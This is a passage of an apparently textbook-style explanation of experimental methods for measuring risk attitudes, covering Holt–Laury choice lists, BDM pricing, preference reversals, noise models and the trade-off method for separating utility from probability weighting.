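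Real prizes 20 times as large raised the average number of safe choices by one, whether or not the same people had seen the original list first. The order of the lists, which is the main alternative explanation, cannot account for the increase from 5.7 to 6.7, because each person in those two groups saw only one list.

It is less clear whether experience has an additional effect. At the 20-times prizes, people who had already filled in the original list made 0.4 more safe choices than people who had not, a difference that was significant at the 10% level in one test (p = 0.09) but not in another (p = 0.18). But the people who filled in both lists had also made 0.4 more safe choices on the original list than a separate group who saw only that one. Order cannot explain that gap, because both groups saw the original list first, so the people who filled in both may have been more cautious from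 the start. However, with 48 people per group and the usual spread of answers, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 0.4 safe choices. The Virginia experiment could therefore easily have missed an order effect as large as South Carolina's, which was also 0.4.

Filippin and Crosetto's collection of later studies also supports the effect of stakes. Using only the first list that each person saw, they still found that people made more safe choices when more money was at stake, though each extra dollar had a smaller effect. The studies differed in many ways besides their stakes, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, but it comes from thousands of people instead of a few dozen.

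### People who switch back

The bounds on r apply only to a subject who switches from safe to risky once. In Holt and Laury's first list, 28 of the 212 subjects went back to the safe option at least once after choosing the risky one. In South Carolina, 16% of subjects did so at the original prizes and 10% at ten times those prizes. In Filippin and Crosetto's pooled data, 14% of 6,962 people did.

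A subject might take the safe option in the first four rows, the risky option in row 5, the safe option in row 6 and the risky option from then on. Her choice in row 5 implies an r below 0.15 and her choice in row 6 an r above 0.41, so no value fits both. Holt and Laury counted the safe choices anyway, which gives her a score of five and an r between 0.15 and 0.41. Other researchers drop such people from the data. *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences Using Field Experiments* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2004) treated such people as indifferent over the rows where they went back and forth, which means this subject's r could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.68.

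In both the 2002 and South Carolina experiments, dropping these subjects barely changed the results. But counting their safe choices biases the measure. A person who tosses a coin in every row will make five safe choices on average, which counts as mild risk aversion. Confusion can therefore make a risk-neutral person look risk averse, and a very cautious person look less cautious than she is. Filippin and Crosetto's data fit this account. People who switched back or made a choice that no preference could justify averaged 5.15 safe choices, compared with 5.63 for everyone else.

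Indifference probably explains only part of the multiple switching. Filippin and Crosetto found much more of it when the rows appeared in random order, somewhat more when the list was longer, and less when experimenters paid real money. Bruner (2008) changed the instructions to emphasise how the payment rule rewards careful answers, and the share of people who switched more than once fell from 13.3% to 2.3% in one format and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another. If most of these people had been indifferent, the new instructions should have made much less difference. Yu, Zhang and Zuo, in *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, argue that people switch repeatedly because they misunderstand this particular task, and also reduced the behaviour with a small change in procedure.

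Some experimenters prevent the problem by allowing only one switch. Every subject then has a valid interval for r, including those who don't understand the task, and the experimenter can no longer use inconsistent choices to identify them. *How to deal with inconsistent choices on multiple price lists* (2019) argues for keeping the inconsistencies because they indicate how precisely the list has measured each person's attitude. Researchers testing whether risk aversion predicts some other behaviour can then give less weight to the noisier measurements.

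### Narrowing the interval

Even a perfectly consistent subject's choices only place r within a wide range. Harrison, Lau and colleagues narrowed the ranges in an experiment with Danish adults. In their iterative version of the list, the subject first indicates the two rows between which she switches, then gets a second list with finer steps between them. If she switches between 50% and 60%, for instance, ten steps of one percentage point would reduce the range for r from 0.26 to less than 0.03. How useful that precision is depends on whether her preference is that exact.

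The Danish subjects also answered four lists with different prizes, from 50 to 4,500 kroner, or about $8 to $687. Each list has its own values of r at which people switch, 36 in all, from −1.84 to 2.21. One list used Holt and Laury's prizes multiplied by 1,000 and stated in kroner, so five safe choices again imply an r between 0.15 and 0.41. On the list with the widest gap between the safe prizes, five safe choices imply an r between 0.34 and 0.52. A person who makes five safe choices on both lists must therefore have an r between 0.34 and 0.41. But if she makes six on the second list, that implies an r between 0.52 and 0.70, and no single r fits both lists. More lists give tighter bounds only for people who make no mistakes and whose r is the same for all the prizes.

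The layout matters too, since people may respond to the rows around a choice as well as to the choice itself. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006) found in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats* that measured risk attitudes varied with the format of the list, the procedures and the group of subjects. But people were generally risk averse in all the versions, so the finding that people are risk averse is more reliable than the estimate of how risk averse they are.

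### One switch, one parameter

The row where a person switches gives an upper and a lower bound on r, which is enough if people differ only in r. If a second parameter can also vary, each row only limits the combinations of the two, and many combinations lead to the same switch.

Probability weighting is an obvious candidate, because the odds change from row to row. Suppose a pessimist under rank-dependent utility (RDU) gives the higher prize a decision weight of 0.4 when its probability is 50%, and 0.5 when its probability is 60%. She then treats rows 5 and 6 as someone under expected utility theory (EUT) with the same r would treat rows 4 and 5. If she makes five safe choices, her r must therefore lie between −0.14 and 0.15, the range for a risk-neutral person under EUT. An experimenter who assumed EUT would put it between 0.15 and 0.41, and could not detect the mistake from her ten answers.

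The same difficulty arises within EUT when utility has two parameters. At any one scale of prizes, some value of r alone fits the average choices well, so you can't tell from a single list whether relative risk aversion rises with the stakes. To estimate r and a together, Holt and Laury needed several scales, and they had to fit a statistical model to all the choices at once instead of using the bounds.

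### Testing for curvature without a formula

The bounds depend on both the shape of the utility function and the number of parameters. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) examines whether people who make many safe choices really have concave utility, the flattening curve that makes a person risk averse under EUT.

Seventy-two people completed a choice list that allowed only one switch. The safe option paid $21 or $16, and the risky option paid $38.50 or $1. Fifty of the 72 made five or more safe choices, much as in earlier experiments. The same people then made twelve more choices, in six pairs, among lotteries over these four prizes.

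Each pair began with a baseline lottery, which a subject compared with two riskier versions. In the first, all the probability of winning $16 moves to the prizes on either side, a quarter of it to $1 and three quarters to $21. The average payoff stays the same, because a quarter of $1 plus three quarters of $21 is $16. In the second, the probability of winning $21 moves to $16 and $38.50 in a way that also preserves the average. Someone with concave utility rejects both changes, since each adds risk and offers no extra money on average. Under EUT, anyone who rejects both must have utilities for the four prizes that lie on a concave curve, and this conclusion doesn't require assuming a formula for the curve.

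In one case, the baseline gave a 21% chance of $1, a 16% chance of $16 and a 63% chance of $21. The first alternative was a 25% chance of $1 and a 75% chance of $21. The second was a 21% chance of $1, a 65% chance of $16 and a 14% chance of $38.50. The other five cases used the same prizes with different probabilities. Under EUT, the probabilities don't affect the answer, so each subject should have responded the same way all six times.

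Subjects chose the baseline both times in only 29.6% of the pairs. Two of the 72 people gave the same pair of answers in all six cases. People who had made five or more safe choices on the list answered as concave utility requires 29.7% of the time, no more often than others, and a test showed no relationship between the two measures (p = 0.64).

Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the choice list is unfit to measure risk aversion, and their argument doesn't depend on the data. Set the utility of $1 at 0 and that of $38.50 at 1, and suppose that a person values $16 at 0.60 and $21 at 0.62. She will make six safe choices on the list, which the usual formula turns into an r between 0.37 and 0.64. But her utility curve is steep at the bottom, nearly flat in the middle and steeper again at the top, so she would happily give up a chance of $21 for a mixture of $16 and $38.50. Any number of safe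 choices is compatible with a curve that is neither concave nor convex. Inferring curvature from safe choices therefore requires the formula, which the list cannot test.

The experimental evidence is harder to interpret. Participants rejected the first change, which adds to the chance of winning only $1, in about two-thirds of their answers, but they accepted the second, which adds to the chance of winning $38.50, in about half. Goeree and García-Pola take such answers as evidence about the shape of utility. That interpretation assumes EUT, which their own results reject for 70 of the 72 people. Someone with concave utility who gives too much weight to a small chance of the best prize could make the same choices. The test is therefore strong evidence against the combination of EUT and concave utility, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

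The lack of correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Because the alternatives have the same average payoff as the baseline, a wrong answer costs little. For someone with r = 0.5, the loss ranges from 5 cents to $1.70 across the twelve choices and is below 60 cents in all but two. Careless answers would make any real relationship look weaker, and with only 22 people making fewer than five safe choices, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

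A researcher can still use the number of safe choices to describe behaviour. On Holt and Laury's original list, a person who deliberately chooses the safe option in row 5 gives up about 18 cents of expected earnings for a narrower range of prizes, whatever the shape of her utility function. The 2023 experiment casts doubt on converting that choice into a value of r and using that r to predict her choices between other lotteries.

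## The same comparison as a choice, a list row and a price

An experimenter can find out in three ways whether someone prefers a sure $16 to the coin toss for $36 or $4. The experimenter can offer the two as a single choice, include them as one row of a choice list, or ask for the lowest price at which the subject would sell the toss and check whether it is below $16. If the subject has a settled preference and reports it without error, the three answers agree. In experiments they often disagree, and researchers have argued since the 1970s about why. Some think the procedures distort people's preferences, some think people have no fixed preference to report, and some think ordinary error can produce most of the disagreement.

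### Selling a lottery to a random buyer

In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure, the experimenter draws a random offer and buys the subject's lottery for that amount if it is at least as high as her stated price. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, explains the procedure as a second-price auction against a bidder who bids at random.

If the coin toss is worth $16 to a subject and she states a higher price, she may miss a chance to sell it for more than it is worth to her. If she states $12, she sells it for less than it is worth to her whenever the offer falls between $12 and $16. Misstating her price can't help her, so $16 is her best answer whatever the offer is.

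The penalty for being slightly wrong is tiny, however. If all offers from $0 to $36 are equally likely, a price s above $16 costs her something with probability (s − 16)/36, and the average loss in those cases is (s − 16)/2, so the expected loss is

(s − 16)² / 72.

Stating $18 costs her 6 cents. Stating $20 costs her 22 cents, but it makes her look risk neutral, with an r of 0 instead of 0.5. If the experimenter pays for only one of ten such answers, the cost of stating $20 falls to about 2 cents. Raising the highest possible offer to $72 would also halve the loss.

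In theory the range of offers shouldn't affect her answer, because stating her true price is best under any range. But *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the upper limit of the range tends to influence the prices people state. Experimenters who set the limit far above anything a real buyer would pay may therefore have recorded biased prices.

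Some subjects also misunderstand the rules. Cason and Plott (2014) had people sell an item with a known cash value of $2, so the right answer did not depend on risk attitudes. They concluded that many subjects had mistaken the procedure for a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price she names. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated their results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. This mistake can badly distort a measured risk attitude. If someone with r = 0.5 believes that she will receive her own price for the coin toss, her best asking price is about $25. An experimenter who takes that as her certainty equivalent will infer an r close to −1 and classify a risk-averse person as strongly risk loving.

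People still tend to ask for too much when the stakes are high. Kachelmeier and Shehata (1992), in *Examining Risk Preferences under High Monetary Incentives*, ran sessions in China, where they could afford to pay some subjects three times their normal monthly income for two hours' work. The larger prizes made people less risk loving, but subjects still demanded much more than the expected value for lotteries with a small chance of winning. They may have overweighted small probabilities, or they may have been in the habit of asking for more than they would accept. The results were very different when subjects had to state buying prices instead, which is evidence for the habit.

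### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If prices and choices both reflect the same preference, a person should put the higher price on the lottery she would choose. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, constructed pairs of bets for which they expected people to do the opposite. Each pair had a P bet, with a high probability of winning a modest sum, and a $ bet, with a lower probability of winning a larger one. The expected values were equal or nearly so. These are the pairs from their first experiment:

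| P bet | $ bet | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 99% win $4.00, 1% lose $1.00 | 33% win $16.00, 67% lose $2.00 | $3.95, $3.94 |
| 95% win $2.50, 5% lose $0.75 | 40% win $8.50, 60% lose $1.50 | $2.34, $2.50 |
| 95% win $3.00, 5% lose $2.00 | 50% win $6.50, 50% lose $1.00 | $2.75, $2.75 |
| 90% win $2.00, 10% lose $2.00 | 50% win $5.25, 50% lose $1.50 | $1.60, $1.88 |
| 80% win $2.00, 20% lose $1.00 | 20% win $9.00, 80% lose $0.50 | $1.40, $1.40 |
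| 80% win $4.00, 20% lose $0.50 | 10% win $40.00, 90% lose $1.00 | $3.10, $3.10 |

Subjects first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced every bet separately. In the first two experiments the bets were imaginary. In the third, 14 students played similar bets for money on a roulette wheel. Each student received long individual instruction in the BDM procedure and then gave every answer three times before it became final.

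| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Type of price | selling | buying | selling |
| Real money | no | no | yes |
| Chose the P bet | 51.0% | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| Priced the P bet higher | 11.6% | 38.8% | 29.8% |
| Chose P, priced $ higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose $, priced P higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, people who chose a P bet later put a higher price on the $ bet 83% of the time. The rate was 51% in the second experiment and 56% in the third. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but putting a higher price on the P bet, was much rarer, at 6%, 27% and 11% of $ bet choices.

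Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether careless answers could explain the reversals. They supposed that a share p of preferences truly favour the P bet, and that people report the wrong preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. For this model to fit the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it cannot exceed 0.25. It comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. People also did not seem indifferent in the choices they reversed. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average for a P bet was 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

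Lichtenstein and Slovic preferred the explanation that subjects price a bet by starting from the amount to win. A subject lowers the $16 to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but by too little. For a 99% chance of $4, she has hardly anything to subtract. In the first experiment, the average selling price was 7 cents below the expected value for P bets and $3.56 above it for $ bets. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The 49 pairs in the second experiment support this account. A larger prize in the $ bet relative to the P bet went with higher prices but was unrelated to choices, while the difference in possible losses affected choices but not prices.

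Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had always chosen a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600. He had priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at 550. Allowing for possible losses, their expected values were about 386 and 385, so he was risk averse in his choices and risk loving in his price for the second bet. Lichtenstein took him through a money pump, a series of trades in which he bought the second bet for 550 points, swapped it for the first and sold the first back for 401, which left him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the point, but he still wanted to play the first bet and felt that 399 was too little for the second. His price of 400 for the first bet was also odd. He explained that he could not have bid any higher, but a bet that can win at most 400 points and might lose 100 is worth less than 400 to anyone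 who prefers more money to less.

The experimenters interviewed eleven students with reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing the money pump, and two never did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets with negative expected values.

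David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results as applied to economics in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They used similar bets, removed features of the design that an economist might blame for the results, and compared subjects who played for money with subjects who did not. Among choices of the P bet, the reversal rate was 56% without incentives and 70% with them. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that payment made people more prone to reversals, because the rate covers only people who chose the P bet, and payment can change who they are. But reversals clearly persisted when subjects played for money. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) made them less common in experiments that combined incentives with repetition, feedback and markets.

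### One row alone and the same row in a list

A choice list avoids asking for a price, but the answer in one row can still depend on the other rows. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, gave students in Barcelona Holt and Laury's list with the dollar prizes tripled and stated in euros. The same students also completed shorter lists with three of the ten rows removed. The table shows how many chose the safe option in the two rows where choices changed most.

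| Rows in the list | Safe at 60% odds | Safe at 70% odds |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 71% | 34% |
| First three removed | 76% | 36% |
| Last three removed | 58% | 18% |

Under the usual formula, a safe choice at 70% odds means r is above 0.68. Removing three rows in which almost everyone takes the risk therefore cut the share of people with an r that high by almost half. The effect also appeared when the list ran from the best odds to the worst, so it does not depend on those rows being at the bottom.

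Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre point out that people who satisfy expected utility theory (EUT) would not respond this way, and suggest that the presence of better prospects may make people more cautious. But they found no significant effect in a second list, which compared a coin toss for €15 or €5 with a rising series of sure sums, and they could not explain the difference between the lists.

Another possibility is that people tend to switch near the middle of a list. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre reject this because the share choosing the safe option in the middle row of a seven-row list ranged from 36% to 97%. This shows that people don't always switch in the middle, but they may still be weakly drawn to it. Removing the last rows, which moves the middle up the list, made people switch earlier, and removing the first rows, which moves it down, made them switch slightly later. In the second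 list, choices in the fourth row also shifted in the directions expected from a weak pull towards the middle, though not significantly.

A more direct test gives some people a single choice and others a list that contains it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such papers, in which people usually chose the safe option more often when they saw the choice alone. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) found a significant gap when people chose between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4, but not between a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4. They took the single choice as the gold standard and concluded that lists give biased answers. Brown and Healy (2018) also found that a list changed behaviour, but when they put its rows on separate screens, they could no longer detect a difference from a single paid choice.

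### Paying for one choice out of many

The people with the list also differed from the people with one choice in that their answer counted only if the experimenter drew that row for payment. Whether this matters under the random payment rule depends on which theory describes how they choose.

Under EUT, if one of ten choices is picked at random for payment, the expected utility of the whole session is the average of the ten choices' expected utilities. Changing one answer changes only its own term in that average, so a subject does best to pick the option she prefers in every row, whatever she does in the others. This follows from the independence axiom, under which adding the same chance of something else to two options does not affect which is better.

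Rank-dependent utility (RDU) lacks this property, because decision weights do not rise in proportion to probabilities. Take a subject with linear utility who gives a weight of 0.61 to an 80% chance of winning, 0.42 to a 50% chance and 0.37 to a 40% chance. If her only choice is between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4, she values the gamble at $2.44 and takes the $3. Now suppose this is one of two choices, each equally likely to count, and the other pays nothing. If she thinks about the session as a whole, she is choosing between a 50% chance of $3, worth $1.26 to her, and a 40% chance of $4, worth $1.48. She now takes the gamble because the payment rule has changed, even though her preferences have not.

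Many researchers who estimate RDU from repeated choices avoid this problem by assuming that subjects treat each choice in isolation. Under this assumption, the random payment rule doesn't distort choices, whatever theory describes the subjects' preferences. But the assumption requires someone who violates the independence axiom within a lottery to respect it across the session. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt argue in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk* that unless people isolate their decisions, the payment rule is an essential part of an experiment's design.

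The BDM procedure depends on the same axiom, because its random offer also turns the session into a compound lottery. Charles Holt argued in 1986 that preference reversals might therefore come from violations of independence, even among people who rank lotteries consistently. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Lichtenstein and Slovic found their highest reversal rate in an experiment with no payment rule.

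Direct tests compare the same choices under different payment rules. Starmer and Sugden (1991) found that subjects did not behave as in the RDU example, where a subject combines the whole experiment into one large lottery. Harrison and Swarthout (2014) compared people who made one choice with people who made many and were paid for one chosen at random. The payment rule significantly affected estimates from a model that allows violations of independence. Cox and colleagues gave different groups the same tasks under several payment rules and found large differences in revealed risk preferences.

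So isolation sometimes fails, but when it does, people may not be doing the calculation in the example. The RDU example fits Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland's finding that the list mattered only when one option was certain. It does not fit Brown and Healy's finding, because putting the rows on separate screens leaves the payment rule unchanged. Their result suggests that seeing the rows together causes much of the problem. The safest way to test EUT against RDU is to have each person make only one choice and pay them for it, but one observation per person is too few to estimate individual preferences.

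### How unequal noise can look like a change of preference

All these comparisons assume that people with stable preferences should choose the safe option as often as their prices or lists imply. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this is true only under special conditions. They use "valuation" for any stated point of indifference, whether a BDM price or the switching point in a choice list.

Suppose the coin toss is worth exactly $16 to everyone. When people state a price, they make errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $2. When they choose, they act as if the toss were worth $16 plus an error with a standard deviation of $8. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the results are:

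| Sure sum offered | Choose the sure sum | State a price below it |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | 40% | 16% |
| $16 | 50% | 50% |
| $18 | 60% | 84% |

At $14, people seem more risk averse when they choose than when they state a price, but at $18 they seem less so. This happens even though their preferences are the same and neither procedure is biased, because more noise brings the share closer to one half. In this example, the two shares agree only if the experimenter happens to offer the amount the toss is worth.

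If the assumptions about errors are loose enough, any pair of shares is compatible with stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore derive which pairs are possible under successively stronger assumptions. If errors are symmetric, the chance that a given person chooses the safe option and the chance that her valuation favours it must both be above one half or both be below it. The same holds for a whole group if preferences are also symmetrically distributed and errors are unrelated to preferences. Without these two further assumptions, more pairs are possible, because a group can mix people with different preferences and different kinds of error.

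They applied these tests to two datasets. The first has 323 experiments from earlier work, nearly all on preference reversals. The second has 424 experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, who had collected choices and valuations from the same people for another purpose. The safe option was more popular in choices than in valuations in 72% of the experiments in the first dataset and 80% of those in the second. The table shows how often each test rejects stable preferences at the 5% level.

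| What the test assumes besides stable preferences | 323 earlier experiments | 424 experiments with linked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in choices and valuations | 56% | 56% |
| Symmetric noise, symmetric preferences, and no relation between them | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise only | 3% | 0% |

Once the noise can differ between procedures, most of the apparent evidence against stable preferences disappears. This difference in noise may also explain the usual direction of the gap. In about 70% of the linked observations, the safe option was worse than the one that would leave people indifferent according to the average valuation, like the sure $14 in the example. At those values, people will look more cautious in choices than in valuations if their choices are noisier.

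But these tests also fail to reject stable preferences in some experiments whose results are hard to reconcile with them. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 51.0% of choices and 11.6% of prices favoured the P bet. The two shares are on opposite sides of 50%, but 51.0% is too close to 50% for the test to reject stability. Stable preferences could produce these shares only if the students chose almost at random, yet most of them never described a preference as slight. Failing to reject stability in 80% or more of the experiments is therefore weak evidence that preferences are stable.

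The linked data allow stronger tests. Suppose a group values a lottery at $16 on average and one member values it at $14. Some of the difference is probably error, so her true value is likely between the two. If she is offered a choice between the lottery and a sure $14, she should therefore choose the lottery more than half the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that people whose valuation was below average and close to the sure amount offered chose the safe option 55% of the time, whereas stable preferences and symmetric errors predict less than 50%.

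For the most demanding test, they assumed that preferences and both kinds of error are normally distributed. They divided the linked data into 84 groupings, each with one valuation task and four or six choices that offered different values for the same lottery. Each grouping had about 800 people on average, enough to estimate the average preference separately for choices and valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of the groupings with one estimation method and 82% with the other.

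These differences had no consistent direction overall. Choices showed more risk aversion in 54% of the groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. The gaps were often large, and by the second method the middle half ran from $9.15 in one direction to $5.52 in the other. Choices tended to show more risk aversion when people compared a sure sum with a lottery that had two possible outcomes, and valuations tended to show more when the lottery had three. There was no clear pattern when neither option was certain.

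A rejection could still mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong. The median valuation in the linked data was $2.77 above the mean, so the distribution is asymmetric and cannot be normal. The figure of about 80% is therefore not an estimate of how often preferences really change. It does show that the same data can seem to support or contradict stability, depending on how much of the data a researcher uses and how much she assumes about the errors. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that the objection also applies to tests of the random payment rule. If a choice that counts one time in ten is noisier than one that always counts, the shares can differ even when everyone isolates.

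### Noise that biases the answer

O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that errors average out within each procedure. Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieder and Wu (2026) instead assume that people perceive a lottery's value imprecisely and that the effect of this imprecision depends on what the procedure requires of them. The same stable preference can then produce different average answers in a list and in separate choices, and their experiments show differences of the kind they predict.

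Suppose a subject has only a vague idea of what the coin toss is worth to her. When she fills in a list, she might compromise between her own impression and the middle of the list's range. If the toss is worth $16 to her and the middle of the list is $20, she might switch at $18. In a single choice between $16 and the toss, she sees no range that could influence her answer. Collecting more answers from her would make the estimate from the list more precise, but it would stay near $18.

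Under this account, a difference between average preferences in choices and in valuations is not evidence that preferences change. The rejections in the 84 groupings could come from unstable preferences, biased errors or non-normal distributions, and O'Donoghue and colleagues did not design their tests to separate the first two. If imprecision is the cause, the gap should depend on how hard a lottery is to evaluate. The contrast between lotteries with two and three outcomes is only a hint that it does.

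Answers in the linked data varied about twice as much in choices as in valuations, which suggests that valuations measure risk attitudes more precisely if preferences are stable. But a single choice is easier to understand and can't be influenced by other rows or a range of offers. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting choices and valuations from the same people to see how far the estimated risk attitude depends on the procedure.

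## Questions that separate utility from probability weighting

In earlier sections, we assumed values for a pessimist's decision weights. To measure these weights, an experimenter needs a rule that links them to probabilities, and questions where curved utility and probability weighting affect the answers differently.

### From probabilities to decision weights

Under rank-dependent utility (RDU), a function w converts the chance of winning at least a given prize into a number between 0 and 1. If the prizes run from best to worst, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the decision weights are

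π₁ = w(p₁) for the best prize, and

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁) for each later one.

The weights add up to 1. With two prizes, the better one gets w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). If w(p) = p, the theory reduces to expected utility theory (EUT).

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced a common form of w in 1992, as part of cumulative prospect theory (CPT):

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

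When the weighting parameter γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which implies weights of 0.19 for a 10% chance, 0.42 for a 50% chance and 0.71 for a 90% chance. Small chances therefore count for too much and large ones for too little. In a lottery with a 10% chance of $40, an 80% chance of $20 and a 10% chance of nothing, the weights are about 0.19, 0.53 and 0.29, so both extreme outcomes gain weight and the middle one loses it. With linear utility, the lottery is worth $17.96, although its expected value is $20.

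On Holt and Laury's list, a person with linear utility chooses the risky lottery only if her weight on the higher prize exceeds 0.448. With γ = 0.61, that weight is 0.42 at a 50% chance and 0.47 at 60%, so she makes five safe choices. As with the pessimist earlier, an experimenter who assumes EUT would put her r between 0.15 and 0.41, when it is actually zero. The error is larger for someone with r = 0.5 and the same γ, who makes eight safe choices and would be assigned an r between 0.97 and 1.37.

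Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?*, argue that this kind of list is unlikely to contain enough information to separate utility from probability weighting as sources of risk aversion. They consider Holt and Laury's version better suited to measuring probability weighting, because its prizes stay fixed while the odds change. To measure utility, an experimenter should instead change the prizes and keep the odds fixed.

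### A chain of equally good lotteries

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), Wakker and Deneffe proposed a way to measure utility without knowing the decision weights. In their trade-off method, the subject states the prize that would make two lotteries equally good. Her answer becomes a prize in the next question.

For example, one coin toss pays $16 on heads and $9 on tails. Another pays x₁ on heads and only $4 on tails. How large must x₁ be to make up for the $5 she loses on tails? If she gives heads a weight of w, her answer satisfies

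w × u(x₁) + (1 − w) × u(4) = w × u(16) + (1 − w) × u(9),

which rearranges to

w × [u(x₁) − u(16)] = (1 − w) × [u(9) − u(4)].

In the second question, x₁ replaces $16, and she states the x₂ that makes a toss for x₂ or $4 as good as a toss for x₁ or $9. This gives

w × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w) × [u(9) − u(4)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal. Dividing both by w gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(16), so the steps from 16 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ add the same utility, whatever w is. Further questions extend the chain, and the experimenter can draw the utility curve by plotting the answers at equally spaced utility levels.

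These are the answers that four people would give:

| Utility and weighting | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no weighting | $21.00 | $26.00 | $31.00 | $36.00 |
| Linear, γ = 0.61 | $22.89 | $29.77 | $36.66 | $43.55 |
| r = 0.5, no weighting | $25.00 | $36.00 | $49.00 | $64.00 |
| r = 0.5, γ = 0.61 | $28.92 | $45.63 | $66.13 | $90.43 |

Weighting makes the steps longer, because the subject gives heads less weight and wants more money to compensate for the loss on tails. But with or without weighting, the steps are equal if utility is linear and grow if it is concave. The square roots of the answers in the last row rise by the same amount each time, as they should for r = 0.5.

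The weight cancels only if it stays the same throughout. Under RDU, heads must therefore always pay more than tails, which is why the chain starts at $16 and not below $9. Under CPT, the prizes must also be all gains or all losses, since gains and losses can have different weighting functions. Because the method can't mix gains and losses, it can't measure loss aversion.

Since w drops out, the experimenter doesn't need to know the probability. Wakker and Deneffe used this in two experiments with imaginary outcomes, giving no exact odds for the trade-off questions. In one, 54 people chose between operations without knowing which of two diseases they had, and the outcomes were years of life. In the other, 42 people chose between investments whose returns depended on an election. Both groups then answered conventional questions with stated probabilities. Everyone gave certainty equivalents,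 and the second group and some of the first also said what chance of the best outcome would make a gamble as good as a sure outcome.

The table compares results for the people whose answers Wakker and Deneffe could use. For the first two methods, it shows how far up the range from x₀ to x₄ people placed the outcomes with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the utility. For the last, it shows the probability they required for outcomes that had these utility levels according to the trade-off answers.

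| | A quarter | A half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility and EUT | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Money: trade-off | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.730 |
| Money: certainty equivalent | 0.216 | 0.462 | 0.697 |
| Money: required probability | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.793 |
| Life years: trade-off | 0.227 | 0.458 | 0.695 |
| Life years: certainty equivalent | 0.177 | 0.392 | 0.630 |
| Life years: required probability | 0.535 | 0.698 | 0.875 |

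People were much more risk averse about years of life than about money when measured by the conventional methods. The trade-off answers suggest that the utility curves for the two were similar, and that the extra risk aversion came from departures from expected utility theory. An analyst who used only certainty equivalents would have attributed the extra risk aversion to the curvature of utility.

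The evidence is less clear for money. The trade-off answers did not differ significantly from the certainty equivalents, though the required probabilities were significantly higher than EUT predicts. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people may pay more attention to probabilities when they have to state one, which would affect the required probabilities in addition to any weighting. The trade-off questions also always came first, so question order may have affected the comparison.

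### Adding the probability weights

Once an experimenter has found prizes spaced at equal steps of utility, they can measure the subject's probability weights with one more set of questions. Mohammed Abdellaoui added this stage in 2000, and Blavatskyy (2006) describes it in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*. The subject compares receiving one of the intermediate prizes from her earlier answers for certain with a lottery between the lowest and highest prizes in the sequence. She then states the probability of the highest prize that would make the two options equally good.

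Take the last person in the table of answers. Her x₂ of $45.63 is halfway in utility between $16 and $90.43, so a lottery between those two prizes is as good as x₂ when the top prize has a decision weight of exactly one half. She will say that this happens at a probability of about 65%. The same question about x₁ gives the probability with a weight of one quarter, about 18%, and x₃ gives the one with a weight of three quarters, about 93%. In a chain of n steps, the general rule is

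w(pᵢ) = i/n.

Under EUT, the stated probabilities would be 25%, 50% and 75%, so the second stage also tests EUT. The experimenter never assumes a formula for u or w.

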